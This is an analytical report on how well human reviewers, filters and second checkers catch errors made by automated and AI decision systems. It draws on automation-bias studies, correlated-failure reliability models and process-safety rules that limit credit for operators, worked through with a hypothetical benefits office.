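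A smaller study, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, does include an unaided comparison. Nine readers assessed 20 brain scans with and without AI. In some scans, the AI had marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery). Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable 19 times out of 30 when working alone, but only 7 times after seeing the AI's marks. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Even without AI, every group rated these scans as suspicious more than a third of the time, so counting every such error made with AI as automation bias would exaggerate the harm done by the AI.

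The European Commission's Joint Research Centre found a different problem in a 2023 experiment with people who hire and lend. Its full report, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, January 2025), describes how 1,411 professionals in Italy and Germany each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan. Their pay depended on how an applicant they had chosen had performed in an earlier task, either adding numbers or repaying borrowed money. One group decided alone. Another saw grades from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw grades from a "generic" AI that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. The researchers told this last group that relying on the AI could lead them to discriminate.

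The professionals were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and didn't follow either very closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose the higher-graded applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned more by following the AI's grades. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the result as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, rather than automation bias.

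But the bias still affected decisions. People deciding alone tended to favour women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI, while the generic AI led to discrimination against women and Italians. The professionals overrode the AI almost half the time, partly to suit their own preferences. Someone auditing only the override rate might have mistaken this for close scrutiny.

The experiment also shows a limit of the catch rate. No single choice between two applicants was provably discriminatory, so there was no list of errors to catch. An organisation worried about discrimination has to compare outcomes for whole groups, with and without the reviewers. In follow-up interviews, participants said they would put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for better guidance on when to override. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction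 on discrimination* (2025) concludes that human oversight alone is not enough to prevent discrimination and may even perpetuate it.

The stakes were a few euros and the applicants were strangers in an online game, so real recruiters may behave differently. People followed the machine more closely in a University of Washington experiment, where they picked three of five candidates for interview with advice from a simulated AI. According to HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias*, their choices came to reflect the AI's racial bias. People deferred to different degrees in the two experiments, but in both, a biased system produced biased decisions even with a person in charge.

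### When people and AI do better together

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems and the two combined, published between 2020 and mid-2023. It measured differences with Hedges' g, which uses standard deviations so that results from different tasks can be compared. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

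Vaccaro and colleagues found that people and AI together did better than either alone when the people were better than the AI (g = 0.46), but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. In more than 95% of the systems they studied, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, as the reviewers in the benefits office do.

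They illustrate this with experiments in which the AI was equally accurate at different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In identifying birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people alone were right 81% of the time and people with the AI 90%.

The bird figures put a minimum on the catch rate. Keeping all of the AI's right answers would have given people only 73%, so to reach 90% they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors in each hundred cases, or 63%. The hotel figures are consistent with any catch rate from 0 to 100%. People could have reached 69% by correcting none of the 27 errors and spoiling 4 right answers, or by correcting all 27 and spoiling 31.

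Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (October 2026), the same researchers, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, published an update restricted to generative AI. AI agents found the studies and extracted the data, with small checks by the researchers, and collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. The pattern was almost the same. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53), but in the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.35). Results were better when people and AI divided the work, for example by handling different parts of a task. That finding is exploratory, since experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

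These averages suggest that if the benefits office's system is more accurate than its caseworkers, letting them overturn its decisions could lead to more wrong ones. The averages aren't conclusive, because the experiments vary widely and trivial and ruinous mistakes count equally in an average score. A reviewer who introduces a few small errors but stops a rare catastrophic one may still be worth having.

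The experiments may also have given people too little chance to learn. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 analysis. Participants typically worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practicing first or finding out which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions with feedback on outcomes.

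When participants saw the AI's explanations but got no feedback, the human and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). When participants got both explanations and feedback, the pair tended to do better than either alone (g = 0.3), although that estimate is uncertain and rests on only 24 results. Feedback would let people learn when a convincing explanation goes with a wrong answer. None of the papers varied feedback deliberately, so other differences between the studies could explain the result. The result is still a reason to worry about the many reviewers who never hear what happened to the files they approved.

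### Clinicians who consult language models

Early trials of language models in medicine mostly compared how doctors performed with and without one. *AI Consilium* (2026) summarises several of them. In a 2024 trial, access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, even though GPT-4 performed strongly alone. In a 2025 trial, doctors using GPT-4 scored higher on patient-care tasks but took longer. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues tested 70 clinicians, with the AI giving either a first or a second opinion. Clinicians did better with either arrangement than with conventional resources, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

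To measure whether doctors catch an AI's errors, researchers have to insert errors into its output deliberately. A 2025 trial in Pakistan tested 44 physicians who had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the physicians, the researchers had inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the physicians in each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

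*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports that physicians averaged 84.9% with error-free AI advice and 73.3% with flawed advice, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment. That difference is averaged over six cases, but the flawed-advice group received sound advice on three of them. If scores on those three were unaffected, the loss on the other three was about 28 points. The physicians had 12.5 minutes per case, had recently trained for the task and were free to ignore the AI, so neither haste nor compulsion can explain the result.

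*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, August 2026) describes a trial in which 46 physicians answered dermatology questions alone, then saw an AI's answer with its cited sources and could change their own. Over 736 decisions, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 of their wrong answers but also abandoned 23 right ones.

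When a physician had started with the right answer and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in 64.6% of cases. The catch rate should also count the cases in which both were wrong from the start, which this figure leaves out. If the physicians' first answers were right in 70.8% of the cases that the AI got wrong, the same as their overall average, the catch rate would be about 46%. It would be lower if the questions the AI got wrong were also harder for people, which is a form of dependence between layers.

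When none of the sources the AI cited seemed to support its wrong answer, physicians kept their own right answer in 23 of 25 cases. When at least one source seemed to support it, they kept their answer in only 8 of 23. Although these numbers are small, the gap is large enough to matter. The citations helped physicians accept good advice, but they also made bad advice more persuasive.

Other ways of presenting an answer may also change the catch rate. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) compared formats for a language model's explanations to radiologists. According to *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy*, step-by-step reasoning led to the most accurate diagnoses, while a list of possible diagnoses, a format doctors know well, made them more likely to follow wrong suggestions. A catch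 rate therefore applies only to the combination of reviewer, system and screen that was measured, and redesigning the screen can make the measurement obsolete.

### A test with planted errors

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and concluded that the vast majority of research suggests people cannot reliably do what such policies expect of them. Newer results are more varied, and the lung pathologists did rather well. Green proposes requiring an agency to show evidence that its particular form of oversight works before it adopts an algorithm. That requirement makes sense even if some reviewers do well.

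Langer and colleagues describe two ways to produce such evidence. An auditor can go through a checklist, confirming for example that reviewers know about automation bias and have a stop button. This is cheap, but reviewers could satisfy every item and still miss most errors. Alternatively, researchers can observe whether reviewers detect and correct wrong outputs, which gives a direct answer but takes expertise and money. A test with planted errors is a fairly simple version of the second approach. The benefits office could run one like this:

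1. Decide what counts as catching an error. The reviewer should have to replace the wrong decision with the right one before it takes effect.
2. Collect real errors that the system has made, from appeals, audits and trial runs, and model the planted ones on them.
3. Fix the number of planted errors, and the number of misses that the office will accept, before the test begins.
4. Have someone outside the team slip the errors into the ordinary queue over several weeks.
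5. Keep the usual targets, staffing and screens. Reviewers may know that the office runs such tests, but not when.
6. Intercept any planted errors that the reviewers miss, so that no claimant suffers from the test.

The number of errors needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose the reviewers' true catch rate is c, and each planted error gives them the same, independent chance of catching it. They will then catch all n planted errors with probability cⁿ. To claim with 95% confidence that their catch rate is at least c, the office needs a test that reviewers with a rate of c or lower would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time. So cⁿ must be at most 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n ln(c) ≤ ln(0.05). Because ln(c) is negative, dividing by it reverses the inequality:

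n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(c)

For a catch rate of 90%, the office needs 29 planted errors with none missed (2.996/0.1054 = 28.4, rounded up). For 99%, it needs 299 (2.996/0.01005 = 298.1, rounded up).

A clean result is a harsh requirement. Reviewers who really catch 95% of errors would have only a 23% chance of finding all 29. The office can allow some misses if it plants more errors, and the binomial distribution shows how many it needs:

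| Catch rate to support, at 95% confidence | No misses | One miss | Two misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 22 | 30 |
| 90% | 29 | 46 | 61 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 | 124 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 | 628 |

The office has to choose its column in advance. If it runs a new test each time the reviewers fail and reports only the one they pass, they will eventually pass by luck.

The planted errors must resemble real ones, because some errors are far easier to catch than others. In Chanda and colleagues' study, physicians held firm 92% of the time against wrong answers without convincing citations but only 35% of the time against wrong answers with them, so a tester who planted only one kind would have missed this difference. In the benefits office, a claimant with an impossible date of birth would be a poor test if the system's real errors come from misreading irregular earnings. If the system makes several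 kinds of error, the test should include them in realistic proportions. If one kind is especially harmful, the office should plant enough errors of that kind to test it separately.

Reviewers also have to work at their normal pace. Giving them twenty files on a quiet afternoon would measure what they can do with plenty of time, and they would probably look harder if they knew someone was watching. Planted errors should be rare enough that reviewers don't start to expect errors more often, which could also make them look harder. If the office plants one error in every 200 files, a test with 29 errors will take 5,800 files, or about three weeks of work. A test with 299 errors would take about seven months.

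The 29 errors were spread among ten reviewers, so the result describes only the team as a whole. It could hide one reviewer who approves everything, and if that person handles all the claims from one district, people there have much less protection than the average. Planted errors test only for mistakes that someone has thought of. To look for others, the office can ask senior caseworkers to decide a random sample of finished claims again, without seeing what the system or the reviewer decided.

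Such a sample also gives a second estimate of the catch rate, from real errors. Suppose reviewers overturned 4,000 claims in a year, and the senior caseworkers' sample suggests that the original decision was wrong in 3,000 of them. The sample also suggests that 2% of the 96,000 approved claims were wrong, so reviewers missed 1,920 errors. The catch rate is then 3,000 out of 4,920, or about 61%, and the other 1,000 overrides were false alarms. If the test with planted errors had given 90%, those errors were probably too easy to catch.

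After the test, the office can show reviewers which errors they missed. Berger and colleagues found that most experiments lacked this kind of feedback on outcomes. To confirm any improvement, the office will need a new set of planted errors. Langer and colleagues note that it is hard to say how often to repeat such tests, and mention system updates and staff changes as possible occasions. Updates deserve particular attention, even when they make the system more accurate, because they may remove the errors that reviewers had learned to spot and leave the ones they usually miss.

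## How to calculate the protection that several layers give together

Once an office knows its reviewers' catch rate, one multiplication gives the errors that remain. If a system gets a share e of cases wrong, and reviewers stop a share c of those errors, then:

residual error rate = e × (1 − c)

The cheaper of the benefits office's two systems gets 5,000 of 100,000 claims wrong. Reviewers who catch 90% of these errors leave 500, those who catch 80% leave 1,000, and those who catch 50% leave 2,500. The better system makes 1,000 errors without review, so reviewers of the cheaper system need to catch 80% of its errors to match it, which is the break-even rate found earlier.

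In general, the break-even rate is 1 minus the ratio of the better system's error rate to the cheaper one's, here 1 − 1/5. It depends only on that ratio, so a system that is wrong ten times as often as another needs reviewers who catch 90% of its errors to match it, however rare errors are in both.

If the office would keep its reviewers whichever system it bought, it should compare both systems with reviewers. When the catch rate is the same for both, the cheaper system still leaves five times as many errors, because the same factor, 1 − c, multiplies both error rates. Reviewers who caught half of the better system's errors would have to catch 90% of the cheaper system's to leave the same number. They may well catch a somewhat larger share when errors are more common. But the reviewer modelled earlier, who caught 32% of errors at the 5% rate and 10% at the 1% rate, would still leave 3,400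 errors with the cheaper system and 900 with the better one.

To include false alarms, let f be the share of correct decisions that reviewers overturn. The residual error rate is then e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f. Suppose reviewers of the better system catch 80% of its errors but overturn 1% of its correct decisions. They miss 200 of its 1,000 errors and create 990 new ones, so claimants would be better off without the review.

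### Easy errors and hard errors

Suppose the office adds an automatic filter that compares each decision with tax records and sends back any that look wrong. Reviewers then check the rest. Tested separately, the filter and the reviewers each catch 80% of the system's errors and miss 20%. If we multiply the two miss rates, we would expect 40 of every 1,000 errors to get past both (1,000 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 40).

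That prediction fails if some errors are harder to spot than others. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 errors are easy to spot, such as a missing payslip, and 200 are hard, such as misread irregular earnings. The filter and the reviewers each catch 95% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones, so each still catches 80% overall.

| | Easy errors | Hard errors | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by the system | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
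| Left after the filter | 40 | 160 | 200 |
| Left after the reviewers | 2 | 128 | 130 |

More than three times as many errors get through as multiplication predicted. The reviewers are as good as before, but the filter has already removed most of the errors they are good at finding, so they catch 70 of the 200 that reach them, or 35%. An office that measured its reviewers' catch rate before installing a filter has to measure it again, using planted errors that the filter would let through.

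Further layers of the same kind add little. A third would leave about 102 errors, where multiplication predicts 8.

Reviewers can also look more effective with a poor system if many of its errors are easy to catch. Suppose the better system makes 1,000 hard errors, and the cheaper one makes the same 1,000 plus 4,000 easy ones. With no filter, the same reviewers would catch 80% of the cheaper system's errors and only 20% of the better system's. They would look four times as effective with the cheaper system, but they would miss 1,000 of its errors, compared with 800 of the better system's.

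### Why separate work does not give separate failures

The filter and the reviewers in this example never communicate, but they fail together because the same claims are difficult for both. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out the mathematics of such shared failures for NASA. They studied systems in which several teams write programs to the same specification and the computer takes the majority answer. Engineers hoped that programs written separately would fail independently.

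In Eckhardt and Lee's model, each input x has a difficulty, θ(x), which is the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on it. Two separately written programs both fail on that input with probability θ(x)². The chance that both fail on a random input is the average of θ² over all inputs, which the definition of variance splits into two parts:

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

Multiplication gives only the first part. The second part, the variance, measures how much difficulty differs between inputs, and it is zero only if every input is equally difficult. In the benefits office, θ is the chance that a layer misses an error. It is 0.05 for 80% of errors and 0.8 for the other 20%, so its average is 0.2 and its variance is 0.09. For every 1,000 errors, the first part gives the 40 misses that multiplication predicted, and the second gives the other 90.

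Eckhardt and Lee illustrated the effect with two coins that each land tails 40% of the time under one condition and 60% under another. If both coins are always tossed under the same condition, and the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time. Both land tails together 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent.

The gap can be far larger when failures are rare. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which a program fails on 0.58% of demands. Multiplying the failure rates of two such programs suggests that they will fail together on about 0.003% of demands, but the true figure is 0.37%, about 110 times as high. Eckhardt and Lee found that, for one hypothetical spread of difficulty, it would take 17 programs to reach a level of reliability that 5 would reach if their failures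 were independent.

An experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson supports the model's main prediction. They ran 27 versions of a program on a million test cases and found far more joint failures than they would have if the versions had failed independently. But as Littlewood and colleagues point out, systems that took the majority answer of three versions were still about ten times as reliable, on average, as single versions. Some groups of three did worse than some single programs. An extra layer may therefore add protection, but an assessor can't calculate how much by multiplying the layers' failure probabilities.

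Layers give more protection together when different cases are hard for each. In a later model by Littlewood and Miller, a case can be harder for one layer than for another, and the variance is replaced with a covariance, which is high when the same cases are hard for both layers. Suppose the office's reviewers phone claimants instead of rereading the documents that the filter has already checked, and they catch 60% of errors, whether easy or hard. After the filter, they would miss 80 errors, while reviewers who reread the documents would miss 130, even though those reviewers catch 80% of errors overall.

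If the reviewers were best at the claims that defeat the filter, the covariance would be negative, and multiplying the two failure probabilities would overstate the danger. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application.

The problem is at least as serious when every layer is an AI model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a test by Nogueira and colleagues of 12 models on 224 programming problems. Different models failed the same tests far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and a majority vote among five of them gave less than half of the expected gain in reliability. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether the layers around AI agents fail independently enough. The combined failure rate depends heavily on the answer. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* considers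 ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. All ten fail together once in ten billion times if their failures are independent, and once in ten times if their failures coincide perfectly.

A person and a machine may share fewer errors than two machines do. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* bases its optimistic projections on the view that an AI's error modes are "entirely distinct from human error modes". That is plausible for lapses of attention, which software doesn't have, but less plausible for a blurred scan, which could mislead both. Counting the errors that both miss would settle the question for a particular system.

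### Common causes and the beta factor

A common-cause failure, like the reactor fire described earlier, can also disable several layers at once. Suppose the government changes a benefit rate, and nobody updates the table that the system, the filter and the reviewers all use. Every error caused by the old rate will then pass every check, even in claims that would normally be easy.

Engineers often allow for such events with the beta-factor method, which the safety standard IEC 61508 suggests for duplicated equipment. They assume that a fraction β of each component's failures comes from a shared cause and that the rest are independent. If each of two similar layers misses a share m of errors, the share that both miss is approximately:

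βm + ((1 − β)m)²

With m at 20% and β at 10%, this gives 5.2%, or 52 errors in every 1,000 instead of 40. The approximation works best when m is small. As each layer improves, shared failures make up a larger share of the errors that get past both. If both layers miss only 1% of errors, multiplying the miss rates gives one error in 10,000 getting past both, while a β of 10% gives about eleven.

Choosing β is the difficult part. SINTEF's *Common cause failures in safety instrumented systems* covers several methods for setting it for a particular plant. An office would have no reason to think that a value for duplicate valves applied to a filter and a caseworker. β would have to be about 62% to produce the 130 errors in the earlier example. An office could estimate its own β by counting the errors that both layers miss, but it could then use that count directly in the calculation instead. The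 method is more useful before a system exists, for testing whether a plan still works when β is 10%, 30% or 60%.

### When reviewers see the machine's answer first

The calculation so far applies when the filter doesn't influence the reviewers. If they can see that the filter has approved a claim, they may check it less carefully. Suppose this lowers their catch rate from 95% to 75% for easy errors and from 20% to 10% for hard ones. The number of errors left then rises from 130 to 154, and the reviewers catch only 23% of the errors that reach them.

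Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, built a model that allows for this influence. They studied software that marks suspicious areas on mammograms for a human reader, who makes the decision. Their formula keeps two separate figures for the reader:

P(reader misses) = P(machine succeeds) × P(reader misses, given that it succeeds) + P(machine fails) × P(reader misses, given that it fails)

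They illustrated it with invented but realistic numbers for women who have cancer:

| | Share of cancers | Machine misses | Reader misses after machine succeeds | Reader misses after machine fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy cases | 90% | 7% | 14% | 18% |
| Difficult cases | 10% | 41% | 40% | 90% |

Together, the reader and machine miss 18.9% of cancers. If engineers made the machine ten times less likely to miss the easy cases, the miss rate would fall only to 18.7%, because readers do nearly as well on those cases without its help. The same improvement on the difficult cases would reduce the rate to 17.1%. Even with a perfect machine, readers would still miss some of the cancers it marked. Strigini and colleagues warn that readers may become less attentive as the machine improves, which would change the last two columns.

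The cancers that the machine misses may be harder to see, so the gap between 40% and 90% doesn't prove that the machine misled anyone. *Automation*, a report on decision aids, compares how people handled the same events with and without an aid, and concludes that people overlooked events the aid had missed because the aid was present. But the aid also raised overall accuracy from 83.68% to 88.67%.

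*How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) found that computer prompts helped readers who were less good at telling cancers from healthy tissue but hindered better readers. An office that measured only the average effect of such prompts could miss the harm to its best reviewers' work.

### More flags than reviewers can read

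Many organisations can't have a person read every file, so they use filters to choose which ones a person sees. *Toward Responsible AI-Augmented Cyber Defense* (2026) models this for security alerts, where any of several detectors can raise an alert and an analyst has limited time. Each new detector catches more attacks but also adds false alarms, and the analyst has to deal with both.

In the benefits office, suppose a filter flags 80% of the cheaper system's 5,000 errors and 5% of its 95,000 correct decisions. That makes 4,000 real errors and 4,750 false alarms, or 8,750 flagged claims. The reviewers have time to examine 10,000 flagged claims a year properly, so they can read all 8,750.

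The office adds a second filter with the same rates. Even if the two filters are independent, which is an optimistic assumption, together they flag 4,800 errors and about 9,260 correct decisions, or roughly 14,060 claims. The reviewers can now read only 71% of the flagged claims. If they choose at random, they will see about 3,410 errors, nearly 600 fewer than with one filter.

The overall catch rate in this arrangement is the share of errors that the filters flag, times the share of flagged files that reviewers have time to read, times the reviewers' catch rate on those files. The office could protect the second figure by reading the most suspicious claims first or by hiring more staff. If it just tells the reviewers to hurry, their catch rate will probably fall instead.

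### Does a second reviewer help?

One remedy for an unreliable reviewer is to add a second, as the EU's AI Act requires for some biometric identifications. If each catches 80% of errors independently, together they catch 96%, but research on pairs of people suggests that the real gain is usually smaller.

In *Automation bias and errors* (2000), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick compared two-person crews with people working alone on two kinds of error: omission errors, in which people miss a problem because the automation didn't report it, and commission errors, in which people follow a wrong instruction from the automation despite evidence against it. Crews were as likely as individuals to make either kind. Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a later review, concludes that automation bias affects teams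 as well as individuals and that training cannot prevent it.

Hospitals provide much more evidence, because many require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2021) reports observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses at a children's hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of these doses. Nurses double-checked almost all of them, but only 36 of the checks (1%) were independent. In 92.5% of cases the check was "primed", meaning that the first nurse shared information that could influence the second.

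Where double-checks were mandatory, doing one was not significantly linked to fewer errors. The odds of an error were 11% lower with a check, but the uncertainty ranged from 35% lower to 21% higher, so a modest benefit remains possible. Where checks were optional, the odds were 29% lower when nurses did one. They may have concentrated more on a check they had chosen to do, or the doses they chose to check may have differed in other ways.

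Other hospital studies give mixed results. *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) reviewed 13 studies. Of the three it rated as good quality, only one linked double-checking to fewer errors. An older comparison, cited in *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications*, found 2.12 errors per 1,000 medicines with two checkers and 2.98 with one. A second checker who caught 29% of the errors the first one missed would produce that difference.

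Douglass, Elder and Watson (2018) obtained a better result in a simulation, reported in *A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check*. According to ECRI's *Independent double checks worth the effort if used judiciously and properly*, nurses checking alone detected 9% of dosing errors, while pairs detected 33% and so still missed two thirds. For a wrong vial, detection rose from 54% to 100%. Multiplying the miss rates of two independent nurses of the same ability gives detection rates of only about 17% and 79%. The pairs may have done better because working together made them more careful, though chance could also explain some of the difference.

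Giving the second person a specific task may matter more than having a second person. In another simulation that ECRI lists, nurses used a checklist for the second check. They detected 80% of wrong-patient errors when the checklist prompted them to verify the patient's identity, and 15% when it didn't.

Mammography is a more encouraging case. According to Cardiovascular Business' *Radiology*, a second reader increases the number of cancers that British screening detects by 4% to 13%. If the first reader finds 80 of every 100 cancers (an assumed figure), the second finds roughly 3 to 10 of the remaining 20, whereas an independent reader of equal skill would find 16. The second reader is useful, but gives much less protection than multiplying the two miss rates suggests.

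Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, describe some reasons why pairs perform worse than expected. Checks become superficial when nurses are rushed, each nurse may leave responsibility to the other (the shirking that Sagan described), and juniors may hesitate to question a senior colleague's work. They recommend reserving independent double-checks for higher-risk situations and providing enough staff to do them.

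A second reviewer would also need 4,000 hours a year to read 100,000 claims at 2.4 minutes each. The office could instead use those hours to double the first reviewer's time on each claim. If it does choose a second reviewer, that person should record a decision before seeing either the machine's answer or the first reviewer's.

### A sensitivity table

The table below shows how many wrong decisions would remain among 100,000 claims under different assumptions. Assessors can replace the figures with their own. Here e is the system's error rate, c the reviewers' catch rate on the files they read, r the share of files they read, and f the share of correct decisions they overturn. In the rows with a filter, c₁ is the filter's catch rate and c₂ the reviewers' catch rate on the errors the filter misses.

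| Assumption | Residual error rate | 5% system | 1% system |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewers | e | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Reviewers catch 90% | e(1 − c) | 500 | 100 |
| Reviewers catch 80% | e(1 − c) | 1,000 | 200 |
| Reviewers catch 50% | e(1 − c) | 2,500 | 500 |
| Reviewers catch 80% but read only half the files | e(1 − rc) | 3,000 | 600 |
| Reviewers catch 80% but wrongly overturn 1% of right decisions | e(1 − c) + (1 − e)f | 1,950 | 1,190 |
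| Filter and reviewers each catch 80%, independently | e(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) | 200 | 40 |
| Same catch rates, with a β of 10% | e[βm + ((1 − β)m)²], where m = 20% | 262 | 52 |
| Filter catches 80%, reviewers catch 35% of what it misses | e(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) | 650 | 130 |
| Filter catches 80%, reviewers who see its approval catch 23% of what it misses | e(1 − c₁)(1 − c₂) | 770 | 154 |

Reading down a column shows which assumption the decision depends on. Without a filter, the cheaper system matches the unreviewed better one if reviewers catch 80% of errors, but leaves three times as many errors if they read only half the files. With a filter, the cheaper system leaves fewer than 1,000 errors in every row, so a buyer whose alternative is the better system with no checks could reasonably accept it. The better system with the same filter and reviewers leaves far fewer errors.

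The last column assumes that both systems make the same mix of easy and hard errors. If the better system made only the 1,000 hard errors, the filter and reviewers would miss 640 of them. If the cheaper system made the same hard errors plus 4,000 easy ones, they would miss 650. The better system would then prevent only ten more wrong decisions a year, and the office might help claimants more by spending the money on finding hard errors. Before relying on the table, an assessor should ask the suppliers which kinds of error the more expensive system avoids.

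## How chemical and nuclear safety rules limit reliance on operators

Engineers at chemical plants have to decide how much weaker an automatic shutdown can be if an operator will also respond to an alarm. The benefits office faces the same problem, except that a failure there leads to a wrong decision rather than a fire or explosion. Engineers use a standard calculation to decide, and regulators restrict the number that engineers may enter for the operator's reliability.

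### Layer of protection analysis

The calculation is called layer of protection analysis, or LOPA. *LOPA* (King, 2015), a paper for process engineers, describes four steps that come before any arithmetic. The team defines the harmful event, lists the failures that could start it, lists the independent layers that could each stop it, and notes any other conditions the event needs, such as a spark to ignite leaking gas.

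The team then estimates how many times a year each starting failure occurs and how often each layer would fail when needed, which engineers call the probability of failure on demand. A layer that fails one time in ten reduces the risk by a factor of 10. For a human check, a factor of 10 means a catch rate of 90%, and a factor of 100 means 99%.

Suppose a fuel tank would overfill once in ten years if nothing intervened, and the company will tolerate one overfill in 10,000 years. The layers of protection together must therefore reduce the risk by a factor of 1,000. By convention, engineers first count the reduction from the other layers, and an automatic safety system must provide the rest.

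| Factor credited to the operator | Factor left for the automatic system | How often the automatic system may fail | Grade it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 1 time in 1,000 | SIL 2 |
| 10 | 100 | 1 time in 100 | SIL 1 |
| 100 | 10 | 1 time in 10 | Below SIL 1 |

The grades are safety integrity levels from IEC 61511, the international standard for automatic safety systems in the process industries. A higher grade requires a more reliable system and more rigorous design, testing and maintenance. Each tenfold reduction in risk credited to the operator lowers the required grade by one. In the last row, the system falls below the lowest grade. Britain's workplace safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), says the standard in practice no longer applies at that point.

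Suppose the operator actually stops only half of the overfills. If the company credited the operator with a factor of 10 and built the automatic system to match, the tank will overfill about once in 2,000 years (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.0005 a year), five times the tolerable rate. If it credited a factor of 100, the tank will overfill about once in 200 years (0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 a year), fifty times the tolerable rate, because the company installed an automatic system that is ten times as likely to fail.

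Real analyses usually include several starting failures. King's worked example has three, which together occur 0.9 times a year. The protective layers fail 10%, 20% and 5% of the time, and the event also needs a condition that is present half the time. Multiplying these figures gives 0.00045 events a year, or about one every 2,200 years. If the first layer were an alarm that nobody answered, the event would be ten times as frequent.

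### Why ordinary claims stop at ten

HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, last updated in 2020, sets out what inspectors should expect when a hazardous site relies on a person to respond to an alarm. If the company claims that this response reduces risk by a factor of up to 10, HSE treats the arrangement as a low-integrity function. The company must still provide more documentation, training, maintenance and testing for that alarm than for an ordinary one.

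If the company claims that the operator's response to an alarm reduces risk by a factor of more than 10, the whole function becomes a safety instrumented system under IEC 61511, including the sensor, the alarm, the operator and the valve or pump they use. The standard allows a person to be part of such a system. But a company that credits its operator with a factor of 100 so that it can buy a weaker automatic shutdown has to show that the alarm function meets the standard.

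That is hard to show, because the function fails if any part of it fails. Suppose the equipment fails 5% of the time. For the function to reduce risk by a factor of 10, the operator can fail at most about 5% of the time when the equipment works. Even a perfect operator could not bring the function to a factor of 100, because that would require the equipment to fail no more than 1% of the time.

The limit of 10 also applies to automatic protection that doesn't comply with IEC 61511, according to *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites* (2009), guidance by a British group called the Process Safety Leadership Group. HSE's guidance on alarms doesn't specify what reliability companies should assume for an operator, which HSE considers a job for specialists. A factor of 10 is therefore the most a company can ordinarily claim, and the company must still justify that figure.

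### What the operator needs

An operator who responds to an alarm has to notice it, work out what is wrong, decide what to do and do it before an accident becomes unavoidable. *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs* (Bridges, Dowell and Massello, 2026) recommends allowing no more than half of the time between the deviation and the accident for the response. It also recommends that the operator have more than 10 minutes if the work is out in the plant, or more than 5 if it is all in the control room.

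Bridges and colleagues cite older estimates for nuclear control rooms, in which workers have a 90% chance of a correct diagnosis if they have 10 minutes and a 99% chance if they have 40. On those figures, operators need at least four times as long to support a claim that they reduce risk by a factor of 100 as they do for a factor of 10. Even then, the chance of a wrong diagnosis uses up the whole allowance for failure, leaving none for a missed alarm, a wrong action or a stuck valve.

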